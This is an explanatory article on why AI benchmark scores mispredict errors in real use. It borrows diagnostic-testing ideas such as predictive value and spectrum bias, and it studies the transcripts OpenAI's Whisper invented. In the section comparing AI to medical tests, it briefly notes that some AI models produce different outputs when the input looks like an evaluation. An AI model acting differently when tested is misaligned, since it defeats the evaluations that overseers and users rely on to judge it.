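# Why AI benchmark scores fail to predict errors in real use, and what diagnostic testing teaches about reporting them

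## Accuracy, error rates and test cases: the basic ideas

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, which AI developers use to measure and compare their systems. The score is usually the share of cases a system gets right. Buyers, regulators and ordinary users tend to expect a system that made few errors on the test to make few errors in real use, but this expectation is often wrong. For example, OpenAI announced its speech recogniser Whisper as near human in robustness, but researchers later found words in its transcripts that nobody had said. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

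Medical researchers have faced the same problem for longer. They measure the accuracy of a blood test or a scan on a chosen set of cases before doctors use it on everyone else, and they have spent decades working out how such measurements can mislead. Much of their vocabulary applies to AI.

### What a benchmark measures

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. They break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the answer key. The dataset contains only the problems and the key, so the claim that a good score reflects mathematical reasoning is an inference, which can be weak.

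Most benchmarks take their test cases from more than one source, so the figures here overlap. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 43.3% included cases written by hand, 42.6% took some from older benchmarks, 38.2% used exams or other existing sources, and 31.2% used cases generated by language models. Only 17.1% drew any cases at random from a defined range of possible tasks. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a plain-language request. Reusing existing material has side effects that are easy to miss. For example, the AIME, a mathematics exam, forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on it is therefore poor evidence of how well the model handles problems with awkward numbers.

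Builders then clean the raw material by filtering it with rules, removing faulty items and settling the correct answers. LibriSpeech, a standard collection for speech recognition, shows how much this sorting matters. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (Frieske and Shi, 2024) describes its recordings as audiobooks read aloud in quiet surroundings. The test material has a "clean" part, where the voice is easy to follow, and a harder "other" part. Frieske and Shi tested the same baseline model on both and found a word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words in the correct transcript) of 7.27% on the clean part and 15.65% on the other.

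Cleaning also leaves faults behind. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists several: annotators mark wrong answers as right, test questions leak into the training data, where a model can memorise them, and companies report their results selectively. Even when the answer key is correct, changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift a model's score drastically.

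Kearns observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. A benchmark score records how a model performed on a test. Researchers who say that a model has a capability ("this model can do mathematics") are predicting that it will also succeed on problems outside the test. Those who call it robust are predicting, further, that it will still perform well when the inputs differ from those in training and testing.

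In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider set of similar questions. The gap between the two can change how models rank. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of science questions, but not in generalized accuracy.

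Suppose a model answers 360 of 400 questions correctly, a score of 90%. The standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 400, or 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 87% to 93%. The interval accounts for chance in which 400 questions the benchmark's builders drew from a pool of similar ones. It assumes that they drew at random, which few builders do, and it doesn't account for users whose questions differ from those in the pool.

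The difference shows in field use, meaning use by real people on their own inputs. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warm versions became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so anyone choosing between the two kinds by score would not have known about the extra errors.

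### How a diagnostic study works

A diagnostic accuracy study compares two results for the same patients, one from the index test, which is the test being evaluated, and one from the reference standard. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist of what such a study must report, defines the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. Doctors used to call this the "gold standard". *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* (Trevethan, 2017) explains that "reference standard" became more common because the gold standards themselves were open to doubt.

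In *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett work through a real example in which all the patients had a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The index test was a lung scan, and the reference standard was an angiogram, an X-ray image of the blood vessels. For 150 patients with reassuring scans and no usable angiogram, the investigators used a second reference standard, which was to withhold treatment and watch for signs of a clot for a year. None appeared. If a "high probability" scan counts as positive and every other scan as negative, the 881 patients fall into four cells.

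| | Clot present | No clot |
|---|---|---|
| **Scan positive** | 102 (a) | 14 (b) |
| **Scan negative** | 149 (c) | 616 (d) |

Four measures follow, by the formulas Trevethan gives:

- Sensitivity, the share of ill people whom the test catches: a / (a + c) = 102 / 251 = 41%.
- Specificity, the share of healthy people whom the test clears: d / (b + d) = 616 / 630 = 98%.
- Positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are right: a / (a + b) = 102 / 116 = 88%.
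- Negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are right: d / (c + d) = 616 / 765 = 81%.

Sensitivity is the proportion of people with a condition who test positive, and specificity is the proportion of people without it who test negative. Predictive values measure how often a positive or negative result, which is all the doctor has, is correct. People often confuse predictive values with sensitivity and specificity. To keep them apart, Trevethan suggests remembering that a dog probably has four legs, but an animal with four legs is probably not a dog.

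The confusion does the most damage when the condition is rare. Suppose we give a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity to 1,000 people in a clinic where half are ill, and then to 1,000 people from a general population where 1% are.

| | 500 of 1,000 ill | 10 of 1,000 ill |
|---|---|---|
| **Ill, test positive** | 450 | 9 |
| **Healthy, test positive** | 50 | 99 |
| **Ill, test negative** | 50 | 1 |
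| **Healthy, test negative** | 450 | 891 |
| **Positive results that are right** | 450 / 500 = 90% | 9 / 108 = 8% |

The test is no worse in the second column. It still catches nine ill people in ten and still wrongly alarms one healthy person in ten. But there are now 990 healthy people to alarm, and their 99 false positives swamp the 9 true ones. In general, with prevalence p (the share of people tested who have the condition),

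positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

A study can therefore report honest figures and still mislead readers about what a positive result means. One common cause, described by Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, is recruiting ill and healthy people separately. Researchers who do this set the ratio between the groups themselves, so their data contain no information about prevalence and cannot yield a predictive value directly. Benchmark builders do much the same when they decide how many cases of each kind to include.

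Bossuyt and colleagues consider it well established that even sensitivity and specificity are not fixed properties of a test, because both vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, however, recommends treating them as stable for practical purposes. The arithmetic above holds them constant, which is fine for teaching, but in practice it is safer to assume that they vary. Assuming that accuracy measured on one mix of cases holds for another is an error called spectrum bias.

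### The AI system as index test

Some AI systems fit this scheme exactly. Newman and Kohn (2020), in *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, appraise a contest in which 23 teams submitted 32 algorithms for finding breast cancer in images of lymph nodes. The organisers had one slide from each of 399 women, gave the teams 270 for training and kept 129 for the test. The algorithms were the index tests. The reference standard was an expert pathologist's judgement where a tumour was obvious, and a chemical stain for the other slides. By that standard, 49 of the 129 test slides contained cancer, so any predictive value computed from them would apply to a laboratory where 38% of slides contain cancer. Newman and Kohn also note that the published study gave little information about the women, so readers cannot be sure what range of disease the slides covered.

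The same mapping applies to speech recognisers and chatbots. The system is the index test, the checked answer is the reference standard, and users' inputs are the patients. A user reading a transcript, like a doctor reading a test result, cannot see whether it is correct and needs to know how often outputs like this one are right. That rate depends on the mix of inputs, just as a predictive value depends on which patients come to the clinic.

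The comparison with diagnostic testing is imperfect in places, though. A scan gives one of a few results, while a generative system can produce any text, so there is no natural "negative" and often no way to fill in all four cells. Exact matching against an answer key avoids this problem by restricting the test to answers with one correct form. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching at least in part. A summary or a piece of advice can take many correct forms, so the reference standard is somebody's judgement.

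One output can also contain several errors. If a speech recogniser turns an hour-long meeting into 600 utterances and invents one of them, the error rate is 0.17% counted by utterance and 100% counted by document. Both figures are correct, so an error rate means little unless the report states the unit.

Users also change what they ask. People who find that a system handles short questions well will start giving it long ones, so the inputs of the first month may be a poor guide to those of the twelfth. Patients, by contrast, do not develop new diseases because a test has become good at detecting the old ones. Some AI models also produce different outputs when the input looks like an evaluation, as Bengio and colleagues report. Medicine offers little precedent for this, since a blood test's results do not change because the test is being studied.

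Because of these differences, the formulas for diagnostic tests can't be applied to AI without checking that they fit. The main lesson of the prevalence example still holds, since it requires only a measured error rate and a change in the cases.

### Fabrication and ordinary mistakes

The errors that matter most here are fabrications, meaning outputs with no basis in the input or the facts. Many sources call them hallucinations but define the word differently. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues applies it to any inaccurate or misleading information that a system presents as factual, which would include a wrong date. Frieske and Shi define it more narrowly for speech recognition, as a transcript that is fluent and coherent but unrelated in meaning to what the speaker said.

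In one of their examples, "millimeter roughly" became "miller made her roughly", a mishearing that anyone can work out by reading it aloud. In another, a sentence about a Captain Lake who no longer looked like a London dandy became a dialogue between an Annabel and her Aunt Rachel, a fabrication that nothing in the original sentence accounts for. Fabrications can also be short. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, give a case where the speaker said "ripped ocean jumper" and the transcript read "Thank you."

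A misheard word often makes a sentence read oddly, which gives the reader a chance to notice the error, but a fabrication reads smoothly. Frieske and Shi consider fabrications especially dangerous for this reason, since people who rely on a transcript may not be listening to the recording.

Some errors are hard to classify as fabrications or not. Frieske and Shi put runaway repetition in a separate category, which they call oscillation. In one example, "indeed ah" came out as a long string of "ay". The transcript contains words that nobody spoke but no false statement, so reasonable people could count it either way. Anyone measuring a field fabrication rate, the share of outputs in field use that contain a fabrication, has to decide beforehand how to count such cases and state the unit. Atwany and colleagues, for instance, divide the number of hallucination errors by the number of audio examples.

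To predict errors in use from an accuracy score, a reader also needs to know what kinds of errors the system made and how closely the test cases resemble real use. A speech recognition system that scores 95% may have got occasional words wrong or invented whole sentences, and its users' speech may be very similar to the test recordings or very different.

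## Whisper: the robustness claim and the fabrications found after release

OpenAI released Whisper as open-source software on 21 September 2022. *Introducing Whisper* (2022) described it as a neural network that "approaches human level robustness and accuracy on English speech recognition". OpenAI acknowledged that Whisper did not beat systems specialised in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, but reported that it made 50% fewer errors than those systems across many other datasets. The company hoped developers would use Whisper to add voice interfaces to many more applications.

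### The evidence for the claim

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, ask why systems that beat people on the LibriSpeech benchmark still made far more errors than people on other recordings. In 2015 a system called Deep Speech 2 reached a word error rate of 5.3% on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings, where people scored 5.8%, and by 2021 the best systems had reached 1.4%. Radford and colleagues suspect that the comparison was unfair. The systems had trained on recordings from the same collection as the test and the people had not, so only the people's scores showed how well they handled an unfamiliar kind of recording.

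They therefore tested Whisper "zero-shot", meaning they used none of the training data that comes with each test set. They had instead trained it on 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts collected from the web. That collection could have included some test recordings, so they removed transcripts that overlapped with the test set they thought most at risk, a set of TED talks.

They compared Whisper with wav2vec 2.0, a model trained on LibriSpeech that had the same score as Whisper on the clean LibriSpeech test. On other recordings, the two models had very different word error rates, shown below.

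| Test recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean part | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| TED talks (TED-LIUM) | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Parliamentary speeches (VoxPopuli, English) | 17.9% | 7.3% |
| Telephone calls (CallHome) | 34.8% | 17.6% |
| Meetings, distant microphone (AMI) | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average of the 13 test sets other than clean LibriSpeech | 29.3% | 12.8% |

The Whisper figures are for Large V2, an improved model that OpenAI trained after the first release. They are good evidence of a real advance, and the test design was stricter than the usual practice of training and testing on the same collection. They also show that a model can be called "robust" and still get more than a third of the words wrong, as Whisper did in the distant-microphone meetings.

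The team also mixed white noise and pub noise into LibriSpeech recordings. Many of the 14 comparison models did better than Whisper when the noise was low, but Whisper did best once the speech was less than 10 decibels louder than the pub noise.

The claim about human accuracy rests on a much smaller test. Radford and colleagues picked 25 recordings, including broadcasts, phone calls and meetings, and bought transcripts from five professional services. Four services used only human transcribers, and their error rates were a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. The fifth gave its transcribers computer assistance, and its error rate was 1.15 percentage points lower than Whisper's. The team concluded that Whisper's English transcription was "not perfect but very close to human-level accuracy".

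That is a fair reading of 25 recordings for accuracy averaged over words. But transcribers with similar word error rates can make different kinds of mistakes, and Radford and colleagues knew that Whisper's differed from people's.

### What OpenAI disclosed

In their limitations section, Radford and colleagues report that larger models had steadily reduced confusion between similar-sounding words, but that many of the remaining errors seemed more stubborn and "decidedly non-human". Whisper could get stuck repeating a phrase, drop the first or last words of a segment, or produce a "complete hallucination", a transcript entirely unrelated to the audio. They don't report how often any of these errors occurred.

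Whisper's developers had seen a milder form of fabrication during development. Early models inserted plausible but almost always incorrect names for the people speaking. Many web transcripts label the speaker, so the models had learned to supply a name even though 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals one. The team fixed this by briefly training the models further on transcripts without speaker labels.

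OpenAI also published a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and where it fails. OpenAI's *Whisper* is the card for a later version, large-v3. Staff at the hosting platform Hugging Face wrote part of it and copied the rest from the original card. It warns that transcripts "may include texts that are not actually spoken in the audio input", and that this may be worse in languages with little training data. It recommends against use in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and strongly recommends that users test the model in their own setting before deploying it.

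OpenAI disclosed in the model card that Whisper could invent text. But a hospital's software supplier who read the card would not have known whether to expect this once in a hundred recordings or once in a million. The announcement included the claim about human-level robustness but no warning about invented text.

### The AphasiaBank study

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) published the first large outside count of Whisper's fabrications in *Careless Whisper*. They used AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group who don't. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The interviewees talked about their lives, retold fairy tales and described pictures. Access to the archive is restricted, so Whisper had probably not been trained on it.

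The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of English speech from 437 people into 13,140 utterances of about a sentence each, averaging ten seconds. They sent these to OpenAI's paid Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023, changing only the language setting, which they set to English. A program compared the two runs to flag suspicious transcripts, which people then reviewed.

The researchers confirmed fabrications in 187 utterances, or 1.4%, and think this is probably an undercount. Some utterances produced a fabrication in both runs, so there were 312 fabricated transcripts. The researchers judged 38% of the 312 to be harmful: 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% made up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% imitated an authority such as a broadcaster or a website. Some transcripts fell into more than one group.

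In one recording, the speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue the father and the cat. Whisper transcribed the sentence correctly, then added one about "a smelly old ol' head on top of a socked, blood-soaked stroller". In another recording, the speaker trailed off after saying that Cinderella danced with the prince, and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!"

In both cases, Whisper transcribed the real words correctly and then added invented text. Koenecke and colleagues often found this pattern. It makes the fabrications harder to spot, because a reader who remembers the start of the conversation will find it accurately recorded.

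The 1.4% fabrication rate comes from sentence-length clips of interviews, about four in ten of them with people who have aphasia, so it isn't an estimate for Whisper's users in general. Rates differed between speakers with and without aphasia. A retest in December 2023 found that OpenAI's updates had removed most of the known cases.

Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 problem utterances through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. They found no comparable fabrications and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. That inference is weaker than it looks because they had selected the 187 utterances for Whisper's failures. A competing service that failed only on other utterances would still have shown no fabrications in this test.

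### What users reported to the Associated Press

In October 2024 the problem reached the general press. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, an investigation for the Associated Press (AP), interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers. Several gave counts far above 1.4%:

- A University of Michigan researcher studying public meetings found fabrications in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected, before he began trying to improve the model.
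- A machine learning engineer at first found them in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts.
- Another developer found them in nearly every one of 26,000 transcripts.

These three counts are anecdotes. The AP story does not say how many meetings were inspected, how the users chose or checked their recordings, which version of Whisper they ran, or what they counted as a fabrication. Only one figure in the story, the 187 from Koenecke and colleagues, comes from a described sample with a published method. The AP reporting isn't fully independent of that study, because Schellmann co-wrote the study and the Pulitzer Center helped pay for both.

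Still, the users' counts don't necessarily contradict the study, which counted fabrications per utterance rather than per transcript. The anecdotes are also good evidence that people who used Whisper on long, ordinary recordings found fabrications without looking very hard.

The most consequential use was in medicine. Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States, had built a tool on Whisper that transcribes and summarises consultations. Burke and Schellmann reported that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using it, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million visits. Nabla had trained the model further on medical language, so neither the 1.4% nor the users' counts measures how often Nabla's tool fabricated text.

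Nabla's tool erased the audio, so no one could check the transcripts against the recordings afterwards. The company's chief technology officer, Martin Raison, cited "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, said, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Deleting recordings of medical visits helps protect privacy, but without the recording as a reference, a doctor who doubts a line in the notes has only memory to check it against.

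Nabla replied that it knew Whisper could fabricate and was working on the problem. It said that no model is perfect and that its tool required clinicians to quickly edit and approve each note, though that could change. During this review, a doctor reading closely would notice a drug they never mentioned, but would be less likely to notice an invented detail that sounds like something the patient might have said.

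An OpenAI spokesperson said the company appreciates the researchers' findings, continually studies how to reduce fabrications and uses feedback when updating its models. OpenAI had also advised against using Whisper for consequential decisions. It is arguable whether a consultation note counts as such a use, but doctors make decisions based on their notes.

### Why speech recognisers fabricate

Whisper has two parts. An encoder converts each 30-second stretch of audio into numbers, and a decoder turns these into text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the decoder computes

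P(next token | audio, text so far),

the probability of every possible next token given the recording and the words already written. When the speech is clear, the audio largely determines the answer. When it is faint or missing, the probabilities depend mainly on which words usually follow one another, and the result is fluent text with no basis in the recording. OpenAI offers much the same account in its model card, as a hypothesis.

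Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model" and suspect that it is partly responsible for Whisper's robustness. This is plausible because knowledge of language helps the decoder recover a word drowned out by a passing lorry. The same knowledge can also lead it to produce words when nobody spoke. If this causes the fabrications, they are hard to remove without losing accuracy, because the good scores also depend on that knowledge.

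Recordings without speech test this account most directly, because any words in the transcript must be invented. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) found that large-v3 produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of quiet room noise, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. When he counted any output at all, even a lone full stop, the rate was 100% for all three groups. Other researchers have found lower rates. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* and other papers cite a 2025 experiment by Barański and colleagues, in which the same model produced text for 40.3% of inputs without speech.

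The settings explain part of the difference. Zolkepli switched off the retries that OpenAI's software makes when a transcript looks doubtful. Radford and colleagues had trained Whisper to output a special marker for silence but found it unreliable by itself, so they added a rule that treats a segment as silent only if the marker is probable and the transcript improbable. Other rules repeat the transcription with more randomness when the text is repetitive or improbable. They used these rules when they compared Whisper with professional transcribers. According to Zolkepli, vLLM, a program that many companies use to run models, lacks most of them, so a company can deploy the same model without most of the safeguards used in OpenAI's test.

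In ordinary speech, pauses have a modest effect on fabrications. Koenecke and colleagues found that voices were absent or barely detectable for 29% of the running time of utterances with fabrications and 26% of the running time of those without. In their statistical model, a rise of ten percentage points in that share raises the odds of a fabrication by about 10%, and each additional word raises them by about 6%.

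The training data probably shaped what Whisper invents. Radford and colleagues found many web transcripts that were incomplete or misaligned with the audio, and although they filtered out the worst sources, some probably remained. A model trained on captions that read "thank you for watching" over closing music can learn to produce the phrase whenever it meets music or silence. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), subtitle-style phrases and applause markers were common in the experiment by Barański and colleagues. Koenecke and colleagues point to reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos, but these are weak evidence about Whisper's training data because they describe how OpenAI used the model after it was trained.

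These causes also help explain why the 2022 tests gave so little warning. Zolkepli searched several speech collections for clips on which a recogniser looped or produced words where a separate detector found no voice. Such clips made up 54.7% of AudioSet, which consists of unedited YouTube audio, but 2.94% of the AMI meetings, 0.39% of a set of earnings calls and 0.05% of VoxPopuli. OpenAI had used the last three in its evaluation. Collections built for speech research are usually cut down to the segments where somebody is talking, which removes most of the audio that triggers fabrications.

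### Speech recognisers in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has since released several successors to Whisper. In March 2025, *Introducing next-generation audio models in the API* (OpenAI, 2025) claimed that a new training method "reduces hallucination", but the results it reported were word error rates. That December, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) reported fabrication figures from an internal OpenAI test with background noise and silence. A new version of gpt-4o-mini-transcribe produced about 90% fewer fabrications than Whisper v2 and about 70% fewer than earlier GPT-4o transcription models. These figures imply that the earlier GPT-4o models fabricated about a third as often as Whisper v2.

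This is a large improvement on the kind of audio that led to fabrications. But a 90% reduction could mean a fall from 40% of clips to 4%, or from 1% to 0.1%, and a hospital would want to know the actual rates.

OpenAI released its newest transcription models, GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe, in July 2026. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor* gives an independent word error rate of 3.31% for GPT-Transcribe, higher than the rates for systems from ElevenLabs, Google and Mistral. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) advises developers to compare the old and new models on their own recordings. Users can now supply a list of expected terms, such as drug names, and the guide recommends checking that none of these appear in the transcript when nobody said them, but it gives no fabrication rate.

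Other companies' recognisers fabricate too. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models on real earnings calls. Two people checked each transcript against the audio, and a third settled disagreements. All seven models fabricated text, in 21.4% to 43.8% of clips. The researchers had picked clips on which the systems disagreed, and they warn that the rates do not reflect ordinary use.

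The newest systems look much better on standard benchmarks. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports fabrications in at most 0.014% of English samples and 0.053% of Mandarin ones across eight recognisers built on language models. The rates were higher, from 0.261% to 1.778%, when speakers switched between languages. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports that two other models of this type, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, rarely fabricated on parliamentary speeches but did so in up to 20% of cases on noisier telephone calls.

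Whisper is still widely used. Zolkepli counted about 4.6 million downloads of large-v3 a month in 2026, against 568,000 for its nearest open rival, and attributes its popularity to its permissive licence and its coverage of 99 languages. Developers also use Whisper's transcripts to train other recognisers. They filter out the fabrications first, but Zolkepli argues that this leaves the new models with no training examples where the correct output is nothing.

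Adding recordings without speech to the training data reduces fabrication, but the model then misses more real speech. One Malaysian version of Whisper trained this way produced words for 16.7% of the room-noise clips, but it recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the original. Zolkepli got a better result by also training on recordings of synthetic voices speaking the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best model produced words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. On real recordings without voices, it still produced words 47.8% of the time, down from 99.9%.

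Medical use of such tools has spread faster than the checks on them. *La transcription automatique en ses limites* (Guillaud, 2026) cites a report in *The Guardian* that Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, had warned of AI scribes getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. These errors may include mishearings as well as fabrications, and patients often spotted them first. The British medicines regulator has decided not to class the tools as medical devices, so, as Healthwatch England points out, nobody oversees their safety and effectiveness across England as a whole.

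## Spectrum bias: how the choice of cases changes measured accuracy

The speech collections that OpenAI used to test Whisper contained little of the silence, music and noise that lead it to invent text. Doctors met a similar problem in the 1970s, when tests that had looked excellent in early studies disappointed them in practice. In a 1978 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein concluded that this happened because researchers had often tried out a test on too narrow a range of ill and healthy people, and had sometimes let the test result influence the final diagnosis. They called the range of patients the "spectrum", which is where the term "spectrum bias" comes from.

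The nitro-blue tetrazolium test, one of their two examples, uses a dye that darkens inside white blood cells fighting bacteria. Doctors hoped it would separate bacterial infections from other causes of fever. It did well when researchers compared patients who had obvious infections with healthy people, but less well on feverish patients whose diagnosis was in doubt.

The other example was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that occurs in bowel tumours and in the fetal gut. In an early report, 35 of 36 patients with cancer of the colon or rectum had CEA in their blood, while healthy people and patients with diseases of other organs had none. LeBel, Deodhar and Brown tried the test at the Cleveland Clinic and reported the results in *Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system*. Their first version detected only 65% of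 these cancers. An improved version detected 82%, but also gave positive results for most patients who had an inflamed bowel and no cancer.

| Patients in Cleveland | Tested | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer of the colon or rectum | 56 | 46 (82%) |
| Inflammation through the whole bowel wall | 18 | 14 (78%) |
| Chronic inflammation of the bowel lining | 8 | 6 (75%) |
| Diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel) | 12 | 8 (67%) |
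| Healthy people | 14 | 2 (14%) |

The test's specificity was 86% among the healthy people and 26% among the 38 patients with inflamed bowels. Doctors need the blood test for people who come in with pain or bleeding, many of whom have an inflamed bowel, and seldom need it to tell a cancer patient from a healthy volunteer.

Even patients with colitis differed between studies. Another team found CEA in only one of 41 patients with colitis, and surgeons then found cancer in that patient. LeBel and colleagues suspected that the results differed because their own patients were extremely ill and needed surgery, while most of the other team's were outpatients.

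The choice of cancer patients matters too. *Evaluation of serum CEA, CYFRA21-1 and CA125* reports results for blood that people gave before they were diagnosed with bowel cancer. At a commonly used threshold, CEA detected 25% of cancers in blood given in the last year before diagnosis and 3% in blood given three to four years before. A lower threshold raised the figure for the last year to 57.5%, but specificity fell from 95% to 81%. The test had changed since the first report, so the choice of patients doesn't explain the whole drop from 35 in 36. Still, a screening test is meant to find people with undiagnosed cancer, and the early study had not included them.

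### Measured accuracy as a weighted average

Suppose a disease has several forms, such as early and late. The sensitivity that a study measures is an average over the forms, weighted by how common each one is among the ill people in the study:

measured sensitivity = (share of type 1 × sensitivity on type 1) + (share of type 2 × sensitivity on type 2) + …

A test might detect 95% of late-stage cases of a disease but 40% of early-stage cases. A hospital study might recruit mostly late-stage patients, while a local clinic sees mostly early-stage ones.

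| | Hospital study | Local clinic |
|---|---|---|
| **Late cases** | 90% | 20% |
| **Early cases** | 10% | 80% |
| **Measured sensitivity** | 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5% | 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40% = 51% |

The test misses about one in ten ill patients in the hospital study and about half of those in the clinic. This is separate from the effect of prevalence, because sensitivity would differ even if the same proportion of people were ill in both places.

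Specificity depends in the same way on the mix of people without the disease. With the Cleveland figures, a study that used only healthy people for comparison would report a specificity of 86%. If half the people without cancer had inflamed bowels, it would be 56%.

A clinic that knows its mix of patients can put those shares into the formula to estimate the accuracy it should expect. It needs a study that reports results separately for every type of patient it sees. It also has to assume that accuracy within a type is the same everywhere, and the two groups of colitis patients show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

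### How much the choice of patients matters

To compare the effect across many different tests, researchers need a single measure of accuracy. They often use the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that an ill person tests positive divided by the odds that a healthy person does. For the lung scans described earlier, with their four cells a, b, c and d, it is

diagnostic odds ratio = (a / c) / (b / d) = (102 / 149) / (14 / 616) ≈ 30.

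A useless test has a diagnostic odds ratio of 1. To measure the effect of a design flaw, researchers divide the ratio from studies with the flaw by the ratio from studies of the same test without the flaw. If the result, called the relative diagnostic odds ratio, is above 1, the flawed studies make the test look better.

*Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) examined 184 studies containing 218 test evaluations. When researchers recruited ill people and a separate comparison group, the relative diagnostic odds ratio was 3.0 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). Pavlou and colleagues explain that such studies tend to compare "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy", which inflates both sensitivity and specificity.

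A threefold rise in the diagnostic odds ratio can correspond to a modest rise in sensitivity and specificity. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16, and tripling that to 48 is equivalent to raising both figures to about 87%. An error of this size is serious for a screening programme, but it is too small to make a worthless test look excellent.

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the analysis on 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which Lijmer and colleagues had used. They estimated a relative ratio of 4.9 for studies that compared severe cases with healthy people. The confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the data are compatible with either an enormous exaggeration or a modest underestimate. Only five studies, from two meta-analyses, had this design. The exaggeration was severe in the meta-analysis of a blood test for certain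 bacterial infections and much smaller in the one on a drinking questionnaire. Another 37 studies had recruited ill and healthy people separately in less extreme ways, and their relative ratio was only 1.1 (0.4 to 3.4).

The disagreement comes partly from the statistical methods. Lijmer and colleagues assumed that a flaw has the same effect on every test, whereas Rutjes and colleagues let the effect vary, which is more realistic and gives wider intervals. The estimate of 3.0 is therefore probably less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

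Milder kinds of selection also matter. Rutjes and colleagues found a relative ratio of 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1) for studies that did not enrol patients consecutively, as they arrived. In an example from Pavlou and colleagues, ultrasound scans for blood clots in the leg had a sensitivity of 70% in a study that enrolled consecutive emergency department patients, but 100% in studies that did not enrol consecutively. Those studies may have left out complicated patients or unclear scans.

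Selection can also make a test look worse. Studies that enrolled patients because a doctor had referred them for the test had a relative ratio of 0.5 (0.3 to 0.9), compared with studies that enrolled everyone with certain symptoms. Rutjes and colleagues suggest that referral leaves a study with the hard cases, because patients who almost certainly have a disease may skip the test and those who almost certainly don't may never be sent for it.

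Sometimes the choice of patients makes little difference. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, pooled nine studies of a test that detects the bacterium's DNA in samples from the spine. Four of the nine had used a separate comparison group. Without those four, sensitivity went from 77% to 80% and specificity from 100% to 99%. The diagnostic odds ratio rose from 213 to 280, though it should have fallen if spectrum bias had inflated the results of those four studies. The interval around 280 runs from 69 to 1,130, so a moderate bias is still possible. But the result makes sense because this test almost never gives a false positive, so an unusually healthy comparison group can hardly improve its specificity.

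The choice of reference standard mattered far more in the same review. Specificity was 62% in studies that checked the test only against laboratory cultures, probably because cultures miss many real cases of spinal tuberculosis.

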